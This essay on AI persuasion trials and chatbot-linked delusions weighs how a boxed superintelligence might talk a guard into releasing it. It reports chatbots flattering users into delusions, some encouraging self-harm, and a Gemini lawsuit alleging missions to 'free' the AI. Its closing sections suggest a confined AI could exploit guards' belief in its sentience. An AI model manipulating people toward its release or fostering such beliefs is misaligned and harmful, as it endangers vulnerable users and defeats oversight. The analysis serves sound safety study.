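*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, reports four experiments. They covered presidential elections in the United States and Poland, a federal election in Canada, and a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs. People exchanged three to five rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for one side. In the American election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved Donald Trump's supporters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale,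 and one arguing for Trump moved her supporters about 1.5 points towards him. The shifts in Canada and Poland were closer to 10 points. About a third of the effect remained more than a month later.

David Rand, who worked on both papers, says in Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) that the effects were perhaps three to four times those of a standard political advertisement. Political advertisements do very little, so the comparison is less dramatic than it sounds. It is more striking that the AI had these effects even though participants knew it would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), which suggests that a warning does not make people immune.

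People may be harder to persuade, though, when they have a reason to distrust the AI. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026) tested ChatGPT's attempts to correct misconceptions about economics, and found that ChatGPT was less persuasive when people saw it as politically biased. A guard who knows that the AI is trying to get out has an even better reason to discount what it says.

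### More facts in less time

Tailoring messages to the reader seems to explain little of the models' success, though people who worry about AI persuasion often imagine messages aimed at a reader's secret weaknesses. In the 2025 trials, Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models information about the person, such as their age, their politics and their reasons for their opinion. This added 0.43 points on average and never more than one. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Unlike the *Science* paper, it found no clear benefit from interaction either.

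Instructions made a bigger difference. The researchers told models to use one of eight strategies, and the best, providing a lot of facts and evidence, moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as it could. Two strategies from earlier research on political persuasion, appealing to the listener's moral values and drawing out the listener's own experiences, moved opinion less than the instruction to be persuasive.

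The 2026 experiments support the same conclusion. The AI made about 37 factual claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when the researchers slowed it down. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in how far they moved opinion. After the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, whether the persuader was a human or an AI no longer made a clear difference. People who talked to the slower AI rated its arguments much lower and felt they had learned less, while their ratings of its warmth fell only about half as much.

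This is good evidence but not proof, because nobody assigned the number of claims at random while holding everything else fixed. A long list of claims might work because each one adds a little, because one of them suits the reader, or because its length makes the case look strong.

The claims also don't have to be true to persuade people. In the 2025 trials, the AI's claims were mostly accurate, but the most persuasive models and instructions tended to produce more false ones. For one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when it was told to concentrate on information, compared with 78% otherwise. In the most persuasive combinations, nearly 30% of the claims were inaccurate.

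Models seem to make more false claims when they make more claims overall, presumably because a model that keeps adding facts eventually runs out of accurate ones. When the researchers told a model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. In Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, Rand says that lies are no more compelling than the truth. They don't seem to be much less compelling either. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether people felt the persuader had lied to them.

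Persuasion starts to become manipulation here, because a reader who could check one claim can't check 37 in a quarter of an hour. If a handful of them are false and he can't tell which, the AI has bypassed his judgment without using any trick he would recognise.

### Looking for a secret phrase

These findings count against the idea that current models win by using secret verbal exploits, phrases that affect the brain largely regardless of their meaning. Such phrases could be short, so if the AI's lead had come from a few of them, it should have kept a good part of that lead with 55 words per reply, but it lost all of it.

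The 2025 trials included a simple search for optimised messages. At each turn, a model drafted 12 or 20 replies, and a second model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations, picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. Researchers have used the same general method to find pictures that excite chosen neurons. The search added about 2.3 points to the effect of freely available models and about 0.6 points to that of commercial ones. It also led the freely available models to argue with slightly more information, adding about one factual claim per conversation.

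The search was very shallow, however. All the drafts were ordinary prose from ordinary models, and a one-in-a-trillion phrase was very unlikely to appear among twenty of them. A superintelligence might search far more widely, so the trials cannot rule out an exploit that nobody has looked for. They do remove one reason to believe in exploits, because the AI's advantage over people has a more ordinary explanation.

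The ordinary explanation also suggests a limit, because an AI can write far faster than a person but its guard cannot read any faster. Six replies of 294 words come to about 1,760 words, which take more than seven minutes to read at 240 words a minute. That is about half of a 14-minute conversation, so even an AI that wrote instantly could fit in only about twice as many words.

Making more claims would probably increase the AI's persuasiveness modestly. Cutting the number of claims from 37 to 12 reduced its effect on opinion by 4.2 points, or about 2.6 points for each halving. If each doubling added 2.6 points, the AI would need more than half a million claims to move opinion by 50 points instead of 14.

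Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025 that a tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model was associated with only about 1.6 extra points of persuasion, less than the difference they found between two versions of GPT-4o. Among models that companies had already trained extensively in their own ways, size had no reliable effect. The trend so far shows no sign of a level of intelligence at which resistance suddenly collapses, but it covers only models well short of superintelligence and can't be reliably extended that far. A superintelligence would presumably choose its claims better, and it could spread them over months.

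### Outside the laboratory

In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) looked for signs that AI was changing the American midterm elections of November 2026, as it should if it is so persuasive, and found none. Tadepalli argues that experiments test "easy-mode persuasion". The participants have agreed to read long messages, whereas people elsewhere close the door or scroll past. Participants' willingness to take part also suggests that they don't hold their opinions very strongly.

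The best evidence for this comes from campaigns that let AI chatbots text voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that such systems can hold thousands of conversations a day. One campaign said that only 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied, and Tadepalli adds that 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. At those rates, if a campaign targeted 100,000 voters, 1,700 would reply and 170 to 340 would stay engaged for that long. Even if the chatbot changed the vote of one in ten of this last group, the campaign would gain at most 34 votes from them.

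Tadepalli's other evidence is weaker. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on advertisements made with AI, over 90% of it in support of Republicans, many of whom lost. But these advertisements were videos, while the trials had tested conversation. One showed a candidate's opponents hiding inside a Trojan horse, and a strategist quoted in KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) thought the advertisements often failed because they were absurd. Tadepalli also notes that polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races, when successful Republican persuasion should have made the polls overestimate them. But many things affect an election, so this is weak evidence about the effect of any one of them.

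He also cites OpenAI's first report on covert foreign influence campaigns that used ChatGPT, none of which had reached much of an audience. Their failure shows that it is hard to find readers, but it is almost no evidence of how the campaigns would have affected people who read them.

Simon makes a similar point about money, citing an estimate that AI could persuade a voter for $48 to $75, compared with about $100 by traditional methods. The AI's words cost almost nothing. Most of the money goes to reaching the voter, so better arguments would not reduce the total much.

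One reply to the sceptics is that people already choose to use chatbots, and an AI they consult every day doesn't have to compete for their attention. Marketplace describes political candidates trying to influence what chatbots tell voters about them. Another reply is that laboratory tests may understate what a model can do, because researchers normally forbid it to lie about who it is.

Linch gives an example from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change their mind. In an OpenAI test with arguments in the style of the forum, paid raters put GPT-4o at about the 78th percentile of human writers. Researchers in Zurich later had the same model post on the real forum without telling anyone, and its success there put it at about the 98th percentile. It posed as various people, including a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. Many people condemned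 the experiment as unethical, but Linch thinks the lack of ethics makes it more realistic, since anyone using AI to seize power would be unethical too. But the forum's users had asked to be persuaded, so the experiment doesn't show that AI can overcome indifference.

Linch places AI's overall persuasive ability, including its use of deception, relationships and mass media, somewhere between a typical human's and a typical professional's. That seems a reasonable guess about influence on the world at large, but it is less relevant to a boxed AI. The guard's job is to read what the AI writes, which removes the sceptics' main obstacle. Unlike the volunteers, though, the guard has a strong opinion about whether to release the AI and a reason to keep that opinion.

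### Getting people to act against their own interests

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not be much better than trained people, particularly teams with simple software, at persuading others to act against their own interests. They thought many persuasion tests failed to measure this ability because participants had nothing to lose by being persuaded.

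The trials since then have tested only half of the prediction, so they don't refute it. AI is clearly better than trained people at changing opinions in short written conversations. But people who change their minds about a transport policy are not acting against their interests, and may even benefit if the AI's facts are right.

The donation experiment comes closer, because people who gave lost money. But they lost less than a pound, and most were presumably acting on a wish they already had to do something worthwhile by giving to Save the Children. The canvassers did not work in teams or have software to help them during the conversation. The coached debaters had used software to prepare, but they also wrote alone.

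The humans in these trials also did not include the most skilled persuaders. Fraudsters persuade victims to hand over their savings, and a man who phoned restaurants pretending to be a police officer got managers to do things that ruined their lives. Ethics committees would not allow a trial that compared an AI with such people on real victims.

In a milder test, researchers could give each volunteer £50 to keep and explain that if they type a certain word, they will lose all of it and nobody will benefit. The researchers would then randomly assign each volunteer to an AI or a team of professional negotiators, which would try to get them to type the word. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction implies that the AI would do little better than the team. If both nearly always failed, that would suggest that persuasion becomes much harder for any persuader once the listener has something to lose.

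### What the companies have decided to watch for

OpenAI dropped persuasion from its safety framework in 2025, the same year Google added harmful manipulation to its own. OpenAI said it would rely instead on looking for misuse after release and on its terms of use, which restrict political campaigning and lobbying.

No published trial shows a model anywhere near OpenAI's old top threshold, which required success with almost everyone and against the listener's interests. The trials have shown neither. Google's threshold is harder to judge, because it refers to "substantial" changes in belief and behaviour in high-stakes settings. A shift of 13 points might count as substantial on the day of the conversation, but hardly after it has shrunk to 2, and none of these trials involved high stakes.

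The companies' own tests measure different things, so they are hard to compare with the trials or with each other. OpenAI's r/ChangeMyView test ranked written arguments and involved no conversation. An early test by Anthropic, which Linch also cites, found that Claude 3 and human writers were about equally persuasive. Google DeepMind's 2026 study of harmful manipulation measured tactics as well as results, which is closer to what the company's threshold describes.

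The models are better than professionals at one narrow task, changing strangers' opinions in writing. On that task they have passed level 2 of the five-level scale, the best car salesman at a local dealership, but nobody has shown that they could also sell more cars. An AI that held millions of such conversations at once would have some of the reach of level 4a, but far less power over each person than a charismatic leader has over a follower. A 14-minute chat is a poor test of whether an AI could lead someone to devote their life to a cause, since human leaders usually need months or years to do that, and some people have now talked to chatbots for that long.

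## Chatbot conversations followed by delusion or harm

In January 2023 a software engineer published an account of falling in love with a chatbot within days. This is the AI-girlfriend case mentioned earlier with the AI-box games. The engineer had studied AI safety for years, understood how language models work, and had looked down on people who thought they were minds. The engineer started the conversation with a one-line prompt asking for Charlotte, an artificial general intelligence designed to be the ideal girlfriend.

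After hours of banter and philosophy, the character began asking whether it was ethical to keep her confined for someone's amusement, and raised it again when the engineer tried to drop the subject. The engineer replied that nobody could free her without access to the model, but soon planned to recreate her by training a better model on their saved conversations. The infatuation ended when the engineer restarted the chat with the same prompt and the character cheerfully explained that she was manipulating people to bring about AI supremacy.

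Technical knowledge and a fear of AI had not protected the engineer. But the engineer was depressed, had just come out of a relationship, and had asked for a girlfriend. The engineer also regenerated replies that made no sense until a better one appeared. Someone who does this is testing messages on themselves and selecting the ones that work best, which a guard would be foolish to do for a boxed AI.

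### Cases from 2025 and 2026

Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in October 2025, and his family later sued Google. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit alleges Google chatbot was behind a user’s delusions and death* (2026), he started using Google's chatbot, Gemini, that August for writing, shopping and travel plans. The family's complaint says that after he switched to a more capable model, Gemini talked to him as if they were lovers and convinced him he had been chosen to free it from captivity.

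The Indian Express' *Gavalas vs Gemini* describes the "missions" that Gemini allegedly gave Gavalas. On one, he drove armed for more than 90 minutes to a site near Miami airport to intercept a truck carrying a humanoid robot, but no truck came. When he sent Gemini a photograph of a nearby car's licence plate, it answered that the people watching him had followed him home. He once asked whether this was a role-playing game, and Gemini dismissed the idea.

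These are allegations in a lawsuit. Google says Gemini told him it was an AI and referred him to a crisis hotline many times. Both accounts could be true, since a chatbot can give a warning in one message and return to the story in the next.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) uses much fuller records than legal complaints, which quote only the messages lawyers choose. It covers 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, or whose families did. All 19 came to treat the chatbot as sentient, and about half developed pseudoscientific theories, such as theories of faster-than-light travel. One person believed that AI was sentient, that OpenAI was committing genocide and that its employees therefore had to die. That person died by suicide while exchanging messages with the chatbot.

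Sometimes the chatbot seems to have played a smaller part. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties who came to an emergency department after a week of increasingly disturbed behaviour. A chatbot had supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice, but the psychiatrists did not consider it the main cause.

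### How a belief can grow in conversation

Psychiatrists use the term *folie à deux* for a delusion that two people share and strengthen in each other. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) argues that something similar can happen between a person and a chatbot.

The path to delusion or harm starts with the chatbot agreeing too readily, a tendency known as sycophancy. Chatbots learn this because companies train them partly on people's ratings of their replies, and people tend to like replies that support what they already think.

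A chatbot's agreement can mislead even a careful person who mistakes it for an independent opinion. Suppose a user gives an idea a 1% chance of being true and treats the chatbot as an honest adviser who would endorse 80% of true ideas and 20% of false ones. Each endorsement then multiplies the user's odds by four. If the user wrongly treats five endorsements as independent, the estimate rises to 91%. If the chatbot would have endorsed the idea whether or not it was true, the estimate should have stayed at 1%.

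*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) studies this problem with a formal model. In the model, even ideally rational users sometimes spiralled into false beliefs. The paper concludes that neither stopping chatbots from inventing facts nor warning users about sycophancy would solve the problem. The model doesn't measure how often real people spiral, but it suggests that careless thinkers aren't the only ones at risk.

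The user and the chatbot then begin to confirm each other's claims. A user who has just been told that an idea is brilliant states it more boldly, and the chatbot bases its next reply on the whole conversation, including the bolder message and its own earlier praise. Futurism's *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* describes a man who believed that Meta AI could transform his surroundings. He asked it to "turn up the manifestations", and it replied that the world was transforming before his eyes.

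Dohnány and colleagues simulated this loop 300 times, with one copy of GPT-4o-mini playing users with different levels of paranoia and another playing the chatbot. Paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other. But no human took part, and the researchers had told some of the simulated chatbots to reinforce paranoia.

A new conversation would normally start without the content of earlier ones, but many chatbots save information about their users between sessions. Some users also carry context over by hand. One user whose logs Moore and colleagues read asked for a message that would preserve the chatbot's personality, pasted it into many new conversations and kept refining it. The chatbot told this user that the message had built a "symbolic consciousness scaffolding".

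Isolation leaves a person without others who might object to what a chatbot says. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who came to spend most evenings alone with a chatbot during treatment for a first episode of psychosis. He had already withdrawn from other people, so his illness may have driven him to the chatbot as much as the chatbot kept him from others.

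*It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes users who drift into delusion over days or weeks, rarely with a single tipping point. This gradual process differs from control by a secret phrase that takes over the brain, which would presumably work faster.

### A test of the mutual-confirmation theory

If the chatbot only echoes the user, its messages should not help predict what the user will write next. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) tested this on about 390,000 messages from the chat logs of 19 people. A language model labelled whether each message endorsed a delusion. The researchers then fitted a statistical model in which each message that endorses a delusion makes later ones more likely, with an effect that fades with each turn.

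If a message starts with strength β and fades at rate λ, its strength after *t* turns is βe^(−λt). The table gives strengths in log-odds, where each extra unit multiplies the odds of a delusional message by about 2.7. The last column shows the average influence across all conversations, which also depends on how often delusional messages occurred.

| Influence | Initial strength | Turns until it halves | Average influence |
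|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

A user's delusional message has a strong but brief effect on the chatbot. The chatbot's effect on the user starts out weaker but becomes the stronger one after about two turns. The largest influence, on average, is that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. Once it has endorsed a delusion, it tends to keep endorsing it, which gives the user more to agree with.

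The model fitted much worse when Mehta and colleagues removed the chatbot's influence on the user. This supports the theory of mutual confirmation, but with so many messages even a slight dependence would be statistically significant. The yes-or-no labels also don't record how strongly a user expressed a belief. If the chatbot tends to endorse a delusion when the user has just sounded very sure of it, its reply will help predict the user's next message even if the reply has no effect on the user. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot prove causation.

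Experimenters can compare chatbots safely by using simulated users. Qubit's *Kiderült, hogy a nagy chatbotok közül melyek hajlamosabbak pszichózisba kergetni a felhasználóit* (2026), an article from a Hungarian news site, reports on a test in which a simulated user called Lee gradually came to believe that reality was a computer simulation. GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro Preview did badly. Grok added invented details to the delusion, while Gemini tried to calm Lee, but often from within Lee's view of the world. GPT-5.2 Instant and Claude Opus 4.5 were more likely to challenge the delusion, and became safer as the conversation went on. Companies have since replaced all five models, but the differences suggest that whether a chatbot reinforces or challenges a delusion depends heavily on how its makers train it.

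### How common it is

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's users show possible signs of a psychotic or manic emergency in a given week. Raicu, an internet ethicist, cites this alongside the company's figure of 800 million weekly users. Together, the two figures imply about 560,000 people. OpenAI also estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.15% may be unusually attached to the chatbot, with some overlap between the groups.

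*Who's in Charge?*, an Anthropic study by Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. The researchers looked for conversations that could distort a user's view of reality and, separately, for signs that this had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief.

The best clinical figures come from medical records. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (2026), Bergson, Vassall and colleagues searched the notes of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at a Tennessee medical centre and found 28 whose psychosis a chatbot seemed to have made worse. BGR's *Is AI Psychosis Real?* describes a similar search of nearly 54,000 records in Denmark. Moore and colleagues report that the Danish search found 38 patients whom a chatbot may have harmed.

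| What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT users with possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week | 0.07% |
| Claude conversations with severe potential to distort reality | 0.076% |
| Claude conversations with signs that this had happened | 0.048% |
| Tennessee patients whose psychosis a chatbot seemed to worsen | 0.013% |
| Danish psychiatric patients whom a chatbot may have harmed | about 0.07% |

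These similar percentages measure different things. Bergson and colleagues say their figure converges with OpenAI's, but theirs is a share of patients over more than three years, while OpenAI's is a share of users in one week. OpenAI also counted people who showed signs of illness whether or not ChatGPT played a role.

OpenAI points out that rare conditions are hard to count. Suppose that 0.02% of users were in such an emergency, and that OpenAI's system caught 90% of them but also wrongly flagged 0.05% of everyone else. It would flag about 0.07% of users, nearly three-quarters of them wrongly. Medical records instead undercount cases, because they miss anyone who never saw a doctor or never mentioned a chatbot.

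Moore and colleagues cite surveys in which 16% of US adults said they had used AI for companionship and 24% reported using chatbots for mental health. These surveys measure how many people might be exposed, but not how many come to harm.

### Why cause is hard to establish

Because so many people use chatbots, some users will become psychotic for unrelated reasons. Roughly 25 in every 100,000 people develop a psychotic disorder for the first time each year. At that rate, about 200,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million users would develop one each year even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone. Many of them would talk to it about their delusions, and some would get encouraging replies.

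Illness can also lead to heavy chatbot use. Someone in a manic state may sleep little and have many ideas to discuss, and a chatbot will answer at any hour. In such cases, the long conversation precedes the hospital admission without causing it.

Logs from people who were harmed can't show whether the chatbots caused the harm, because there is no comparison group. Moore and colleagues left out logs with no sign of delusion. They found sycophancy in more than 70% of the chatbots' messages, but users who weren't harmed might have received just as much.

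The timing of the cases is weak evidence that chatbots contributed. Doctors recorded 24 of the 28 Tennessee cases after May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model known for flattery. But more people were using chatbots by then, and doctors may have become more likely to ask about them. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how patients use language models, concludes that the evidence so far cannot establish that chatbots cause psychosis or make it worse.

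Researchers can't ethically try to make people delusional, but a company could test whether a safer model helps. It could release the new model to a random half of its users first and compare how many in each half later showed signs of psychosis. OpenAI reported that an update to GPT-5 cut unsatisfactory replies in conversations about mental health by an estimated 65%, but that figure doesn't measure whether fewer people became ill.

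I think chatbots probably make some people's delusions worse. The proposed mechanism is plausible, the logs are consistent with it, and telling a frightened person that someone really is following him is probably harmful. It is much less clear how many people would have stayed well without a chatbot.

### Directed and undirected influence

Influence is directed when a system chooses its messages because they lead towards a particular outcome, as mind control would require. It is undirected when the system chooses them for some other reason, such as sounding plausible or pleasing the user, and nobody intended the outcome.

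To tell the two apart, we can look at what the system does when the person starts to move away from the outcome. A system that was steering someone would try to bring them back. The chatbots in the logs did not do this consistently. After 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm, the chatbots discouraged self-harm about 56% of the time and encouraged or assisted it about 10% of the time. The engineer's Charlotte also gave herself away after a restart, which a manipulator with a lasting plan would have avoided.

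The Gavalas complaint describes something that looks more like steering. Gemini allegedly dismissed his doubts and, according to Legal Newsline's *Lawsuit*, urged him on when he said he was afraid to die. But a chatbot that was only keeping a story going would also do this. The family's lawyers allege that Google designed Gemini never to break character and to maximise engagement. If so, Google was trying to hold his attention, which it lost when he died.

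Training can push a chatbot towards harmful influence without anyone intending it. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with at least a moderate potential to undermine their judgment. A company that trained its chatbot to get a thumbs-up might therefore make such conversations more common.

Some users hand over control without much persuasion. Sharma and colleagues describe people who called Claude "Master", asked permission for basic decisions and wanted it to command or punish them. A system that did intend to control people could easily exploit such a person, but that person would already have been willing.

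### A foretaste of control, or a sign of vulnerability?

The engineer thought that a real AGI with goals of its own would have won long before the infatuation ended. On this view, if chatbots with no plan can leave people ready to kill or die, a superintelligence that chose every message for its effect should be able to do much more.

It probably could do more, but these cases are weak evidence about whether it could do so to a chosen person. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots, so even a very rare reaction will harm many of them. Even if we assume, very generously, that ChatGPT caused every emergency OpenAI counted, a randomly chosen user would have only about a 1-in-1,400 chance of having one in a given week. A deliberate controller would have to multiply those odds by about 1,400 to give a particular guard an even chance of succumbing that week.

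The content of the delusions is a better reason to worry. A confined AI would benefit greatly if its guard believed it was conscious and unjustly imprisoned, and many users already form a similar belief about chatbots without any AI having planned it. All 19 people in the logs took the chatbot to be sentient, and fear that someone would erase "their" chatbot was common. Gavalas allegedly set out to free his. A superintelligence that wanted to be released might only have to encourage a belief that lonely users form anyway.

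Others think these cases mainly reflect the users' prior vulnerability. In a *Lancet Psychiatry* review that BGR quotes, Hamilton Morrin writes that chatbots might amplify delusions, particularly in people already vulnerable to psychosis, and that it is still unclear whether they can cause psychosis in anyone else. In Tennessee, 25 of the 28 patients had previously taken psychiatric medication. The researchers judged that the chatbot had worsened existing symptoms in 18 cases and triggered new symptoms in previously healthy people in only three.

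Families sometimes dispute this. Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot* reports a lawsuit by a North Carolina couple who say that Gemini, on a school laptop, led their "once-healthy" 13-year-old daughter into a life-threatening obsession. The claim that she had been healthy is hard to check because early signs of illness are easy to miss.

But a user's vulnerability and a chatbot's influence can both contribute to the same case. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a user's vulnerabilities and habits combine with the chatbot's sycophancy and errors. The chatbot's influence still matters even if it harms only vulnerable people. Coercive groups also succeed mainly with the minority of recruits who respond to them.

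Vulnerability can also change. The engineer might have laughed at Charlotte in a better year. A company that screens its guards only when it hires them could miss a later divorce or a month of bad sleep. It would do better to interrupt the process by wiping the AI's memory between sessions, limiting how long any one guard talks to it, and assigning a colleague who never talks to it to read the logs.
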